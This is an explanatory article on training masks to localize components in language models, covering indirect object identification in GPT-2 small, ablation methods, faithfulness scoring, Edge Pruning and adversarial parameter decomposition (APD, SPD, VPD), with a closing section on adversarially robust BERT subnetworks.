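# Adversarial objectives for localizing model components, and how to tell a learned mask's mechanisms from its artefacts

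## How a mask is trained to find the components behind a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the field focuses on localization, which means finding the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. For example, a researcher might look for the parts of a language model that keep track of the people in a sentence, to explain an error or predict how the model will handle unfamiliar text.

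One common way to localize a behaviour is to train a mask, which assigns each component of the network a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the component stays. Components are the parts that a researcher can switch off individually, such as attention heads, neurons, connections between two parts, or pieces of a weight matrix. Switching a component off, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, is called ablation. An optimizer adjusts the numbers to switch off as many components as possible while preserving the behaviour. The remaining components and their connections form a circuit, which the researcher offers as the explanation of the behaviour. The rest of the network is called the complement.

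This procedure tests the circuit inside a network that the researcher has altered, so a small circuit that performs well there may not describe what the intact network does. One proposed remedy, adversarial ablation, extends the procedure by training the mask against the most damaging ablations of the components outside the circuit.

### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position on its own. Heads and blocks read from a running total, the residual stream, and add their own outputs to it. In simplified form, part i of the network computes

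yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁),

where y₀ is the embedded text and the other terms are the outputs of earlier parts. Because the input is a sum, a researcher can remove the contribution of part j to part i and leave j's contribution to everything else in place. The network then becomes a graph, with heads and blocks as nodes and their contributions to one another as edges. A circuit is a subgraph, and a mask can cover nodes, edges or both.

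The running example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the indirect object (Mary) minus its raw score for the subject (John). Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object scored higher than the subject 99.3% of the time.

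Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads. Some detect a repeated name, others keep later heads from attending to it, and "name mover" heads copy the other name. Two heads make the correct name less likely. Eight backup heads normally copy little, but take over when an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers.

### Training the mask

The weights of the network stay frozen throughout, and only the mask changes. The procedure has five steps:

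1. The researcher chooses the components. Attention heads give a short list, 144 in GPT-2 small. Edges give finer detail and a much longer list, since their number grows with the square of the number of nodes.
2. Each component i receives a trainable number mᵢ, where 1 keeps the component and 0 ablates it.
3. The network processes an example with a mixture, mᵢaᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)rᵢ, in place of each component's output aᵢ. Here rᵢ is the replacement value that ablation supplies.
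4. The optimizer adjusts the mask to lower a loss, which adds the damage to the behaviour to the size of the mask. Steps 3 and 4 repeat over many examples.
5. The researcher rounds every mᵢ to 0 or 1 and reads off the circuit.

In its general form the loss is

L(m) = D(intact network, masked network) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ.

The sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily keeping a component is penalised. D measures how much of the behaviour is lost. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' next-token predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The alternative is a task loss, which depends only on whether the masked network gives the right answer.

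A task loss and a KL term can lead to different circuits. On IOI, switching off the heads that push against the correct name improves the answer, so a task loss favours leaving them out, while a KL term favours keeping them because they are part of how GPT-2 small makes its prediction. However, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that a KL term over the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for changes unrelated to the task. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) combine both terms in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*.

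Rounding needs some care because it changes the network that the optimizer trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pruned small transformers in which most weights are zero. After training each mask, they searched for the number of components that just met a target loss. This number sometimes differed substantially from the one training had produced. They also had to rescale the rounded network's outputs, and were unsure whether doing so was principled.

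### Gradients through an on-off switch

A model with 144 attention heads has 2¹⁴⁴ possible masks, or about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to try. Gradient descent avoids this search, but it needs a loss that changes smoothly with the mask, and the number of switched-on components changes only in whole steps. Letting mask values vary between 0 and 1 makes a smooth loss possible, but the optimizer can then shrink many values a little. A value such as 0.4 leaves it unclear whether the component belongs to the circuit.

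Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, devised a relaxation that several circuit-finding methods have since borrowed. Their own aim was to compress networks, so they trained the weights along with the switches. Each switch, or gate, is a random variable with a trainable parameter α. To sample it, the program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

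s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed temperature. It then stretches s to run from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1, and clips whatever falls below 0 or above 1. The clipping gives the gate a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and the result is known as the hard concrete distribution. With α at 1 and β at the usual 0.66, about 17% of draws are exactly 0, another 17% are exactly 1, and the rest lie between. Raising α moves the draws towards 1.

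Gradients pass through the sampling step because its randomness comes from u, which does not depend on α, so a small change in α produces a small change in most sampled gates. The sparsity penalty is the expected number of gates above zero, which has the simple formula Σᵢ σ(log αᵢ − β log(−γ/ζ)). After training, Haider and colleagues keep a component if the probability that its gate is above zero exceeds one half.

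The straight-through estimator is cruder. It uses a mask value of exactly 0 or 1 on the forward pass, but computes the gradient on the backward pass as though the value had come from a smooth function, usually a sigmoid. Yu and colleagues implement this by adding to a soft score s the difference between its rounded value and s, and blocking gradients through that difference. The total is 0 or 1, but its gradient is that of s. Louizos and colleagues had pointed out that the estimator's gradient is biased, because it belongs to a different function from the one the network evaluated. Gao and colleagues accept the bias. They also tried pruning with the method of Louizos and colleagues, but could not improve on their own results.

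### What replaces an ablated component

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found it noisy and suggested this was likely because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies across those inputs and preserves whatever they share, so the choice of reference inputs matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead of over indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. One name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, and an average over such sentences would have preserved this repetition, which the circuit has to detect.

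Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the one it takes on another input, typically the same sentence with other names, so the component always holds a value that the network can produce. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), points out that the choice of the other input largely defines the task. If the other sentence replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to choose the right name over a random name, which is a narrower task than producing the right name.

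Researchers disagree about which of these is the most demanding. Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation because, they argue, the alternatives leave too much information behind. On IOI, they compared the signals along each edge before and after resampling and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction), against 0.597 for a completely different sentence. The high similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because two sentences that differ only in their names should produce similar signals, and the small remaining difference may be what decides the answer.

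Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation to resampling within a pair of matched prompts, because resampling preserves whatever the two prompts share. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable in a Python program is a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs but is the same within each pair, so resampling leaves the name intact, and the circuit can omit the components that copy it. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is a weaker condition than letting ablated components take any value they have during pretraining. In early results, their circuits had much more difficulty meeting the stronger condition.

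A newer variant, *optimal ablation*, also trains the replacement. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) applies it to edges, learning a constant vector for each removed connection jointly with the mask, both trained to preserve the output.

### Scoring the finished circuit

A faithfulness score measures how closely the network's output matches that of the intact network when the complement is ablated. Wang and colleagues take the gap between the two average logit differences. For their hand-built circuit it was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio,

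f = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of intact network − score with everything ablated),

so that 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the network. Other researchers report the KL divergence, where lower is better. Whatever the formula, the number belongs to a circuit together with an ablation method. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Miller and colleagues that scores can change substantially with the method of ablation.

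A circuit is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour. The simplest test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the network, its complement, which should fail to produce the behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put the complement's score into the same ratio, so the ideal value is 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar test, which it calls necessity.

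Wang and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires the circuit and the whole network to respond alike when both lose the same set K of the circuit's components, for every possible K. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Keeping only one yields a perfect faithfulness score but leaves out half the mechanism. Removing all of that circuit's components reveals the omission, because nothing is left of the circuit while the network still answers correctly using the other one. There are too many possible sets to check them all. The IOI circuit found by Wang and colleagues looked complete when they drew K at random, but when they built K greedily, choosing heads to make the mismatch as large as possible, they found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

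A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Many researchers just report the fraction of edges that remain. Wang and colleagues instead require that each component matter once some set of other components is removed. This allows for redundant components such as backup heads, which contribute little until the regular name movers are removed.

### Two early methods

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) trained a mask to find the components of LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model, that fetch the value of a variable in simple arithmetic problems. They trained it on a list of effects that the right components should have. Each training item consisted of an original problem, an alternate problem and a target answer. The method inserted activations from the alternate problem into selected components while the model processed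 the original, and the loss measured how far the output was from the target.

Davies and colleagues stated two desiderata. If the alternate problem gives the variable x a different value, inserting activations from that problem should change the model's answer to the alternate problem's answer. If the alternate problem only swaps addition for subtraction, the answer should not change, because fetching a value does not depend on what the model then does with it. The mask covered 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks, and a sparsity term penalised the number that received inserted activations. The components of interest are those whose activations the mask replaces, rather than those it leaves unchanged.

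Training selected nine heads and one MLP block. On held-out problems, inserting activations into these ten components produced the alternate's answer in 84% of the cases where it should, against 18% with no insertion, and left the answer unchanged in 82% of the cases where it should. Davies and colleagues checked only the first digit. The results carried over to multiplication, which was absent from training. With the first desideratum alone, training selected ten MLP blocks, nearly all of them late in the network. Inserting activations into these blocks changed the answer in 93% of cases but preserved it in only 11% when the operation changed. Plausibly, these blocks write the finished result, so overwriting them changes the answer whatever the variable was. Adding one condition to the loss thus led to an almost entirely different set of components.

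Edge Pruning uses only a preservation objective. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every edge a hard concrete gate z. Each part of the network then receives the sum, over earlier parts, of z × (output on the real prompt) + (1 − z) × (output on a corrupted prompt). For IOI, the corrupted prompt uses the same template with different names. Because each part receives its own mixture, the program has to store all earlier outputs separately instead of as one running total, which takes a lot of memory.

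The loss is the KL divergence plus a term that pushes the fraction of removed edges towards a target that rises during training. Training with edge gates alone tended to stall with too many edges left, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each node that can remove all its outgoing edges together. They then threshold the gates, for instance at 0.5, to get a circuit. On IOI, they trained with 200 examples and tested on 36,084. Their circuit, with 98.8% of edges removed, was as faithful as one with 96.8% removed found by ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges one at a time. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79% on a logic task, compared with 82% for the full model.

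Later work has confirmed that trained masks score well against other methods on such measures. In the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, a mask-based method came close to the best score for IOI in GPT-2 small, though it needed too much memory for the larger models. Haider and colleagues reduced memory use by masking nodes, down to single neurons. On IOI they removed 76% of attention heads and half the MLP blocks and still reached 96% accuracy. But their circuit matched the model's full predictions less closely than an Edge Pruning circuit that kept all the MLP blocks, with a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.17.

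### How a mask can mislead

Bhaskar and colleagues qualify their own results by noting that a circuit can match the network's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent the computation behind them. Mechanistic faithfulness is the stricter requirement that the circuit describe the computation the intact network performs. A mask can fail this requirement in three ways, each of which can be stated as a testable claim.

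A mask may select a correlate, which is a component whose activity tracks the behaviour without helping to produce it. On IOI, a head might carry the name "Mary" at the end of the sentence although nothing later in the intact model uses it. If the head is part of the mechanism, changing its value in the intact network should alter the answer more than an equal change to a comparable head outside the circuit does. If the change has no such effect, an experimenter still has to rule out compensation by other heads before calling the head a correlate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

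A mask may create an artefact, which is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour only because of how the complement was ablated or how the mask was trained. Haider and colleagues worry that pruning with zero or mean ablation might assemble a new solution from the network's parts. They prefer resampling, which they call "actively adversarial" because the corrupted prompt points to a wrong answer. However, that prompt is fixed in advance, with no search for the worst one. A circuit that is not an artefact should keep its score under ablations that were not used in its training, including ablations of only some of the complement. A training procedure that cannot create behaviour the network lacks should also fail to find a good circuit where the network has no mechanism for the task.

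Finally, the circuit may be one of many that would work. One can test this by repeating the search from different starting values and with different samples of prompts, then checking whether it returns largely the same components. If the searches return circuits of equal size and score that share few components, a head's absence from any one circuit is not evidence that the network doesn't use it.

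## Training a mask against an adversary that chooses the ablations

The methods described so far score a circuit only with its whole complement ablated at once. Suppose the complement contains one attention head that raises the score for "Mary" by 2 and another that lowers it by 2. Ablating both leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the loss doesn't penalize leaving them out of the circuit, even though the intact network uses both. Ablating only one of them would change the logit difference and reveal the omission.

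Adversarial ablation searches for such combinations during training. One optimizer looks for a small set of components that preserves the output, while a second, the adversary, ablates the other components in whatever way changes the output most. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed this idea most fully in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because an earlier method of theirs was called APD. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

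VPD also differs from ordinary mask training in that it masks pieces of weight matrices, and it learns these pieces at the same time as it learns which of them are necessary for each input.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix W of the trained network as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each subcomponent c is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector U_c and a row vector V_cᵀ. Given an input x, it computes V_c · x, which measures how far x points in the direction V_c, and adds that multiple of U_c to the output. The remainder Δ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents fail to reproduce, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum to the original matrix.

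A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), and a decomposition limited to one piece per dimension could not separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues gave their model's 24 matrices 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were still in use at the end of training. They did not decompose the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

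There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and most don't explain how the network works. VPD selects among them by requiring that most of the pieces be unnecessary on any given input.

### What a causal importance permits

A second network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. If g is 0, ablating the subcomponent by any amount should leave the output unchanged, and if g is 1, the subcomponent must not be ablated at all. The masks in the previous section were fixed for an entire behaviour, but g changes with the input because different sentences use different parts of the network.

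The predictor is an eight-layer transformer that takes the activations entering all 24 matrices and returns 38,912 values for each token. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it analyses.

In VPD, g is only a lower limit on how much of a subcomponent remains. The mask m, which is the amount that actually remains, can lie anywhere from g to 1. A number r between 0 and 1, called a source, fixes the position within that range:

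m = (1 − r) · g + r · 1 = g + (1 − g)r.

(In the formula for ordinary mask training, r stood for the replacement value. Here it stands for the setting that the adversary controls.) The formula gives these masks:

| Causal importance | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| g = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When g = 0, the subcomponent can be anywhere from absent to whole. When g = 0.5, at least half of it remains, and when g = 1, the source has no effect.

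The program then builds a masked matrix, W′(r) = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, and runs the network with it. The remainder always has a causal importance of 0, so its mask m_Δ can take any value. Each token position has its own masks, so the network applies slightly different matrices at different positions in the same sentence. Because the ablation scales weights down, it doesn't require choosing a zero, mean or resampled activation as the replacement.

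### Why the output must hold for every setting

The condition that VPD aims for is

f(x; W′(r)) ≈ f(x; W) for every r,

where f(x; W) is the network's output on input x. Setting every source to 1 restores the original network exactly. Setting every source to 0 makes each mask equal to g, which is the usual test of a circuit. The condition also covers everything in between, including networks that keep some unimportant subcomponents whole, drop others and halve the rest.

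*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025), which introduced APD, explains why the usual test is too weak. Suppose a network with weights θ can do many tasks, and someone trains a separate expert network for each task without looking at how the original does it. Each expert's weights are treated as one component, and a last component is θ minus the sum of the experts' weights. The components then add up to the original network, and on every task a single expert gives the right output when all the other components are off. But the components may have nothing to do with the original network's mechanisms.

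Partial ablation exposes this decomposition. Keep the first expert, P₁, and leave every other component half on. The weights are then

P₁ + ½(θ − P₁) = ½(θ + P₁),

which is the average of two unrelated networks. There is no reason to expect such an average to do the task.

Testing intermediate mask values can also reveal effects that switching a single subcomponent fully on and off would miss. Suppose the output depends on one subcomponent's mask value m as max(0, m) − 2 max(0, m − ½), which two neurons can compute. This expression is 0 at both m = 0 and m = 1, but ½ at m = ½. A researcher who tried only the two extremes would conclude that the subcomponent is unused.

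Bushnaq and colleagues also impose the condition because they want to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents suffices for a first sentence and another set for a second, the combined set should work on both, because keeping both sets is one of the permitted settings for each sentence. If only the usual test held, the subcomponents added for the second sentence might spoil the output on the first.

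The condition also limits how the large predictor can influence the output. With 540 million weights, the predictor could compute the next token itself and encode the answer in its choice of which subcomponents to switch on. But VPD requires the output to stay the same when the unimportant subcomponents are switched back on in arbitrary amounts. Switching them back on would scramble any answer encoded this way.

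### The adversary's objective

Nobody can check every r, since there is a separate source for each subcomponent at each position and each can take any value from 0 to 1. VPD therefore searches for the worst setting it can find. Its central loss is a contest over the KL divergence D between the outputs of the intact and masked networks:

min over U, V and g of [ max over r of D( f(x; W), f(x; W′(r)) ) ].

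The adversary changes r to raise the divergence, while training updates the decomposition (the vectors U and V and the predictor of g) to lower it. The original weights W stay fixed.

To search for r, the adversary uses projected gradient ascent. It computes how the divergence would respond to a small change in each source, moves every source in the direction that increases the divergence, and resets any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end. In symbols,

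r ← clip(r + η ∂D/∂r, 0, 1),

where η is the step size. The program used in training replaces the plain gradient step with one from Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step for each variable.

In the mask formula, ∂m/∂r = 1 − g, so the adversary has full control over a subcomponent with g = 0 and none over one with g = 1. The other derivative is ∂m/∂g = 1 − r, so a subcomponent's causal importance g receives a training signal only to the extent that the adversary is currently ablating that subcomponent.

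Take two subcomponents, A and B, that change the score for "Mary" by +2 and −2, and suppose that both start with g near 0:

1. The adversary leaves A on and ablates B. The score rises by 2, and so does the divergence.
2. Ablating B caused the damage, so the gradient raises B's causal importance. A receives no signal, because its source is 1.
3. With B now protected, the most damaging choice is to ablate A, which lowers the score by 2.
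4. The gradient raises A's causal importance as well.

Both subcomponents end up marked as important, as Bushnaq and colleagues intend for components that can be removed together but not separately. Training can instead change U and V until the two effects are no longer in separate subcomponents. The fixed sum limits these changes, because anything taken out of one subcomponent has to reappear in another or in the remainder, which the adversary also controls.

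### The other four terms

The complete loss is

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_Δ,

with the coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their language model.

The stochastic term measures the same divergence as the adversarial one, but with sources drawn at random from 0 to 1. Its main purpose is to stop training from stalling early on. It also keeps the decomposition from concentrating on the worst case at the expense of ordinary ones. For more variety, the program masks only a random selection of the 24 matrices each time it computes either term.

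Without a penalty on g, the predictor could satisfy both of these terms by returning 1 everywhere, which would ablate nothing. The importance term prevents this by adding up |g|^p over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, a causal importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, and optimization is easy. At p = 0.4, the same value adds about 0.4, so the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents with importance above zero. The coefficient on this term is among the hardest to set. If it is too high, the output deteriorates, and if it is too low, each input needs too many subcomponents.

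The frequency term encourages splitting a rank-one matrix that serves two unrelated mechanisms that are never active together. Splitting it would give a clearer description but would not reduce the importance penalty, because one of the halves is needed whenever the whole was. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing for strongly positive inputs and something unrelated for strongly negative ones. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. If s is the sum of |g|^p for one subcomponent over a batch, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent needed at 1,000 positions contributes about 9,970, while two subcomponents, each needed at 500 positions, contribute about 8,970 in total, so splitting lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the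 best measure of simplicity.

The last term, L_Δ, is the average squared size of the entries in the remainder. A remainder can have a high rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. In principle the adversary should prevent that, since it can ablate the remainder freely, but its search is imperfect, so the penalty is a second safeguard. The coefficient is ten million, but the average square it multiplies is tiny, 0.0000024 by the end of training.

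### The training loop

Training begins with 400 steps that only fit U and V to the original weights. The main loop then runs 400,000 times:

1. The program draws 64 passages of 512 tokens, runs the intact network on them, and stores its outputs and activations.
2. From the activations, the predictor computes g for every subcomponent at every position.
3. The program draws random sources, builds the masks and measures the stochastic divergence.
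4. The adversary takes up the sources it had at the end of the previous batch and improves them with two steps of gradient ascent.
5. The program measures the adversarial divergence with these sources and adds up the five terms. The gradients of this pass lower the total loss by changing U, V and the predictor, and they also give the adversary its third step upwards.

The sources in step 4 persist from batch to batch, so the search continues from where it stopped and three steps per batch are enough. Starting afresh each time would require many more steps to reach a damaging setting, and each step needs another pass through the network.

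Persistence also leads the adversary to learn mainly ablations that do damage on many texts. During training, each of the 64 slots in the batch has its own source for each subcomponent at each position. The slot's text changes with every batch, but its sources carry over. Adam typically moves a value by about its learning rate, here 0.01, so a source needs around 30 batches, each with a different passage, to get from 0 to 1. That is too slow to adapt closely to any one passage.

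Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately keep the adversary from tuning its ablations to each input, because it could then turn harmless interference into a large error. Ideally, they would use one set of sources for the whole dataset, but they found that this took too much compute for training.

Evaluation uses a different procedure because persistent sources might get stuck. The decomposition could learn to hold them at a setting that is only locally the worst, which would make the training loss look better than it should. Each evaluation batch therefore gets new sources and more steps, at least 20. All passages in the batch share one source per subcomponent, so the adversary must find a single ablation pattern that does damage across the batch. As a rule of thumb, the number of steps times the learning rate should be about 2. This lets a source cross its whole range, and taking more, smaller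 steps makes the search finer.

An evaluation like this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. If the adversary fails to find a damaging setting, there may be none, or the search may have been too short. For example, the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model held up reasonably well against 20 search steps but collapsed at 160.

### From attributions to random ablations to an adversary

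VPD is the third in a series of methods that all aim for inactive components to tolerate partial ablation in any combination. Braun and colleagues stated this aim in early 2025. The methods differ in how their training procedures try to achieve it.

In their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each component was a complete set of weights, as large as the network itself. The components had to sum to the original weights. For each input, APD estimated the effect of removing a component P_c from the gradient of the network's outputs f_o with respect to its weights:

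A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇_θ f_o(x) · P_c)² ).

The program then kept the k components with the highest estimates, ran the network on their sum alone, and trained that sum to reproduce the original output. A third loss penalised an approximation of each component's rank to make the components simpler.

Braun and colleagues thought checking the condition about partial ablation directly would take too much computation, so they used the gradient formula as a substitute. During training, they ran the network only with the selected components on and all others off. Afterwards, they verified in one toy model that ablating random combinations of inactive components had little effect.

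*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three reasons for replacing APD. APD used too much memory, since every component was as large as the network. It worked only in a narrow range of settings, and in particular it needed a good value of k, the number of components active on an input, which is unknown for any realistic model. It also relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what an ablation will do. For example, when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient is close to zero, but a full ablation may still have a large effect.

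Their replacement, SPD, introduced the rank-one subcomponents, the learned causal importance and the mask formula. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full component stores about 2.4 million numbers and a subcomponent stores 3,840. Researchers no longer have to set the number of active subcomponents in advance, because the penalty on g determines it for each input. SPD also ablates the subcomponents instead of estimating the effect of ablating them. It draws every mask at random between g and 1, so each combination has some chance of being tested.

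SPD has four losses. One matches the original weights, two preserve the output under random masks (applied to all matrices together in one loss and to one matrix at a time in the other), and one keeps g small. Each subcomponent has its own predictor, a tiny network whose only input is how strongly the model's input activates that subcomponent. Because the subcomponents are rank-one, a mechanism spread over several matrices is split into several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards. On small models with planted mechanisms, SPD succeeded in cases where APD struggled.

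Problems appeared when the group moved on to language models. The condition covers every case, but random masks test only the average case, which is far from the worst case when there are many subcomponents. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each affect a score by 1, half of them upwards and half downwards. With random sources, the effects largely cancel, and the total is typically about 3 away from zero. An adversary that keeps the upward half and ablates the rest gets a total of 50, which a random draw has practically no chance of approaching.

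When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, a search could find settings under which the masked network predicted worse than chance. They therefore added the adversarial loss, along with the frequency penalty, the explicit remainder and the much larger predictor. They also fixed a fault in SPD that had let masks fall slightly below zero, which made training unstable.

It is uncertain whether this approach will scale. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the network's final output is a weak training signal for a matrix many layers earlier, so they train each matrix to reproduce its own output instead. On one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, VPD's subcomponents did no better than chance in a test of whether the texts that activate them have something in common. Adding VPD's ablation losses to their own method had mixed or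 negative effects, so they left those losses out. The Gemma test measures whether the subcomponents are interpretable, not whether they withstand adversarial ablation.

### Pruning for one behaviour

A full decomposition marks every subcomponent that matters for any of the model's predictions, usually hundreds even for a short sentence. To explain a single prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues run a second, much smaller optimization that closely resembles the mask training in the previous section.

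They freeze U and V and discard the predictor. Each subcomponent that had a causal importance above 0 on this prompt gets its own trainable g at each position, starting from the predictor's value. The loss is now a task loss, which depends only on the probability of "her" at the chosen position, plus a penalty on g. As in the full method, the task loss weights random and adversarial masks equally, and the adversarial masks are found with four steps of ascent each time. After 2,000 updates, the subcomponents whose g is still above 0 form the circuit.

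With just one prompt, the adversary cannot share its sources across a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues instead let it control only the subcomponents that already had some causal importance on the prompt. The others receive random masks. This stops the adversary from exploiting interference from thousands of inactive subcomponents, but it also makes the test depend on the original decomposition having picked the right candidates.

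### The recipe for ordinary circuits

None of this requires rank-one subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the problem with non-adversarial pruning probably affects most work that uses masks to find circuits, because that work uses the learned mask itself as the ablation. In their method, the learned values only set limits within which the ablation can vary.

Bushnaq has proposed a simple recipe for circuits made of ordinary nodes or edges, such as attention heads:

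1. The researcher selects the nodes to keep.
2. For each remaining node, the adversary decides whether to ablate it, with zero or its average as the replacement, or to leave it on.
3. The adversary makes these decisions by gradient ascent on a mask over the complement, looking for the combination that raises the loss most.
4. It has to use the same combination for every prompt in a batch.

In the mixture formula for ordinary masks, kept nodes have mᵢ = 1, and the adversary sets mᵢ for all others. If an optimizer selects the nodes, its trainable value for each node can replace g in VPD's formula, and the optimizer and adversary can train against each other as in VPD.

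For IOI, a researcher might keep 20 heads of GPT-2 small and let the adversary choose which of the other 124 to ablate. If those 124 include the two opposed heads from the start of this section, the adversary can ablate the one that favours "Mary" and leave on the one that works against "Mary". The adversary has to ablate the same heads for every prompt in the batch, so this hurts the circuit's score only if each of the two heads behaves consistently across many sentences. A circuit that omits both heads then scores badly, and the researcher has to add at least one of them.

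Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before each part of a transformer reads it. Ablating many components changes the scale, which can strengthen or weaken the remaining signals and so help a circuit reach the right answer by accident. Some researchers prevent this by fixing the scale at its value in the intact network. Bushnaq thinks training against an adversary should also make this fix unnecessary, because a circuit that depends on one particular scale will fail when the adversary restores some of the ablated nodes.

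Unlike VPD, the recipe requires the researcher to choose a replacement value, and the result may depend on that choice. Both methods can also miss a redundant circuit. In the earlier example of a network with two identical circuits, a researcher can keep one and let the adversary ablate the other. However the adversary ablates the second circuit, the answer stays the same while the first is intact, so the omission goes undetected. Detecting it still takes a completeness test like that of Wang and colleagues, which ablates components that the mask keeps.

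## Other adversarial and opposed objectives, and what each one locates

Researchers also use "adversarial" for objectives that don't involve searching for damaging ablations. In some, an adversary attacks something else, such as the input text. Others have no adversary, only two masks or two loss terms with opposite aims. Each objective selects components for a different property, so its results support a different claim about the network.

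### An adversary that changes the input

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that lead a model to a wrong answer, such as a film review with a few words replaced by synonyms. In *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) looked for the weights that help BERT, an early language model, withstand such changes. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains sparser subnetworks that can reach almost the same accuracy when trained alone.

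Zheng and colleagues gave the weights hard concrete gates and trained them with the loss

min over m of [ average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(x + δ; m ⊙ θ), y ) ] + λR(m).

Here m ⊙ θ is the network's weights multiplied by their masks, y is the correct label, ℓ is the classification loss and R is the sparsity penalty. The adversary uses gradient ascent on δ, a change of limited size to the vectors that represent the text, to maximize the classification loss. The optimizer adjusts the mask to reduce the same loss.

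This is a min-max objective like VPD's, but the adversary controls a different variable. The adversary never switches the excluded weights back on, so training doesn't test whether the subnetwork still works when some of them are restored.

After training the mask, Zheng and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest mask parameters, returned the others to their pretrained values and fine-tuned them again. The resulting subnetwork classified 93.8% of IMDB film reviews correctly, close to the 94.1% of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. Under attack by TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with synonyms, accuracy fell to 55.6% for the subnetwork and 12.2% for ordinary BERT. A mask trained without the adversary gave only 5.4% under this attack, so the adversary accounts for the gain. The benefit also carried over to a kind of attack not used in training, which had changed vectors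 slightly rather than replacing whole words.

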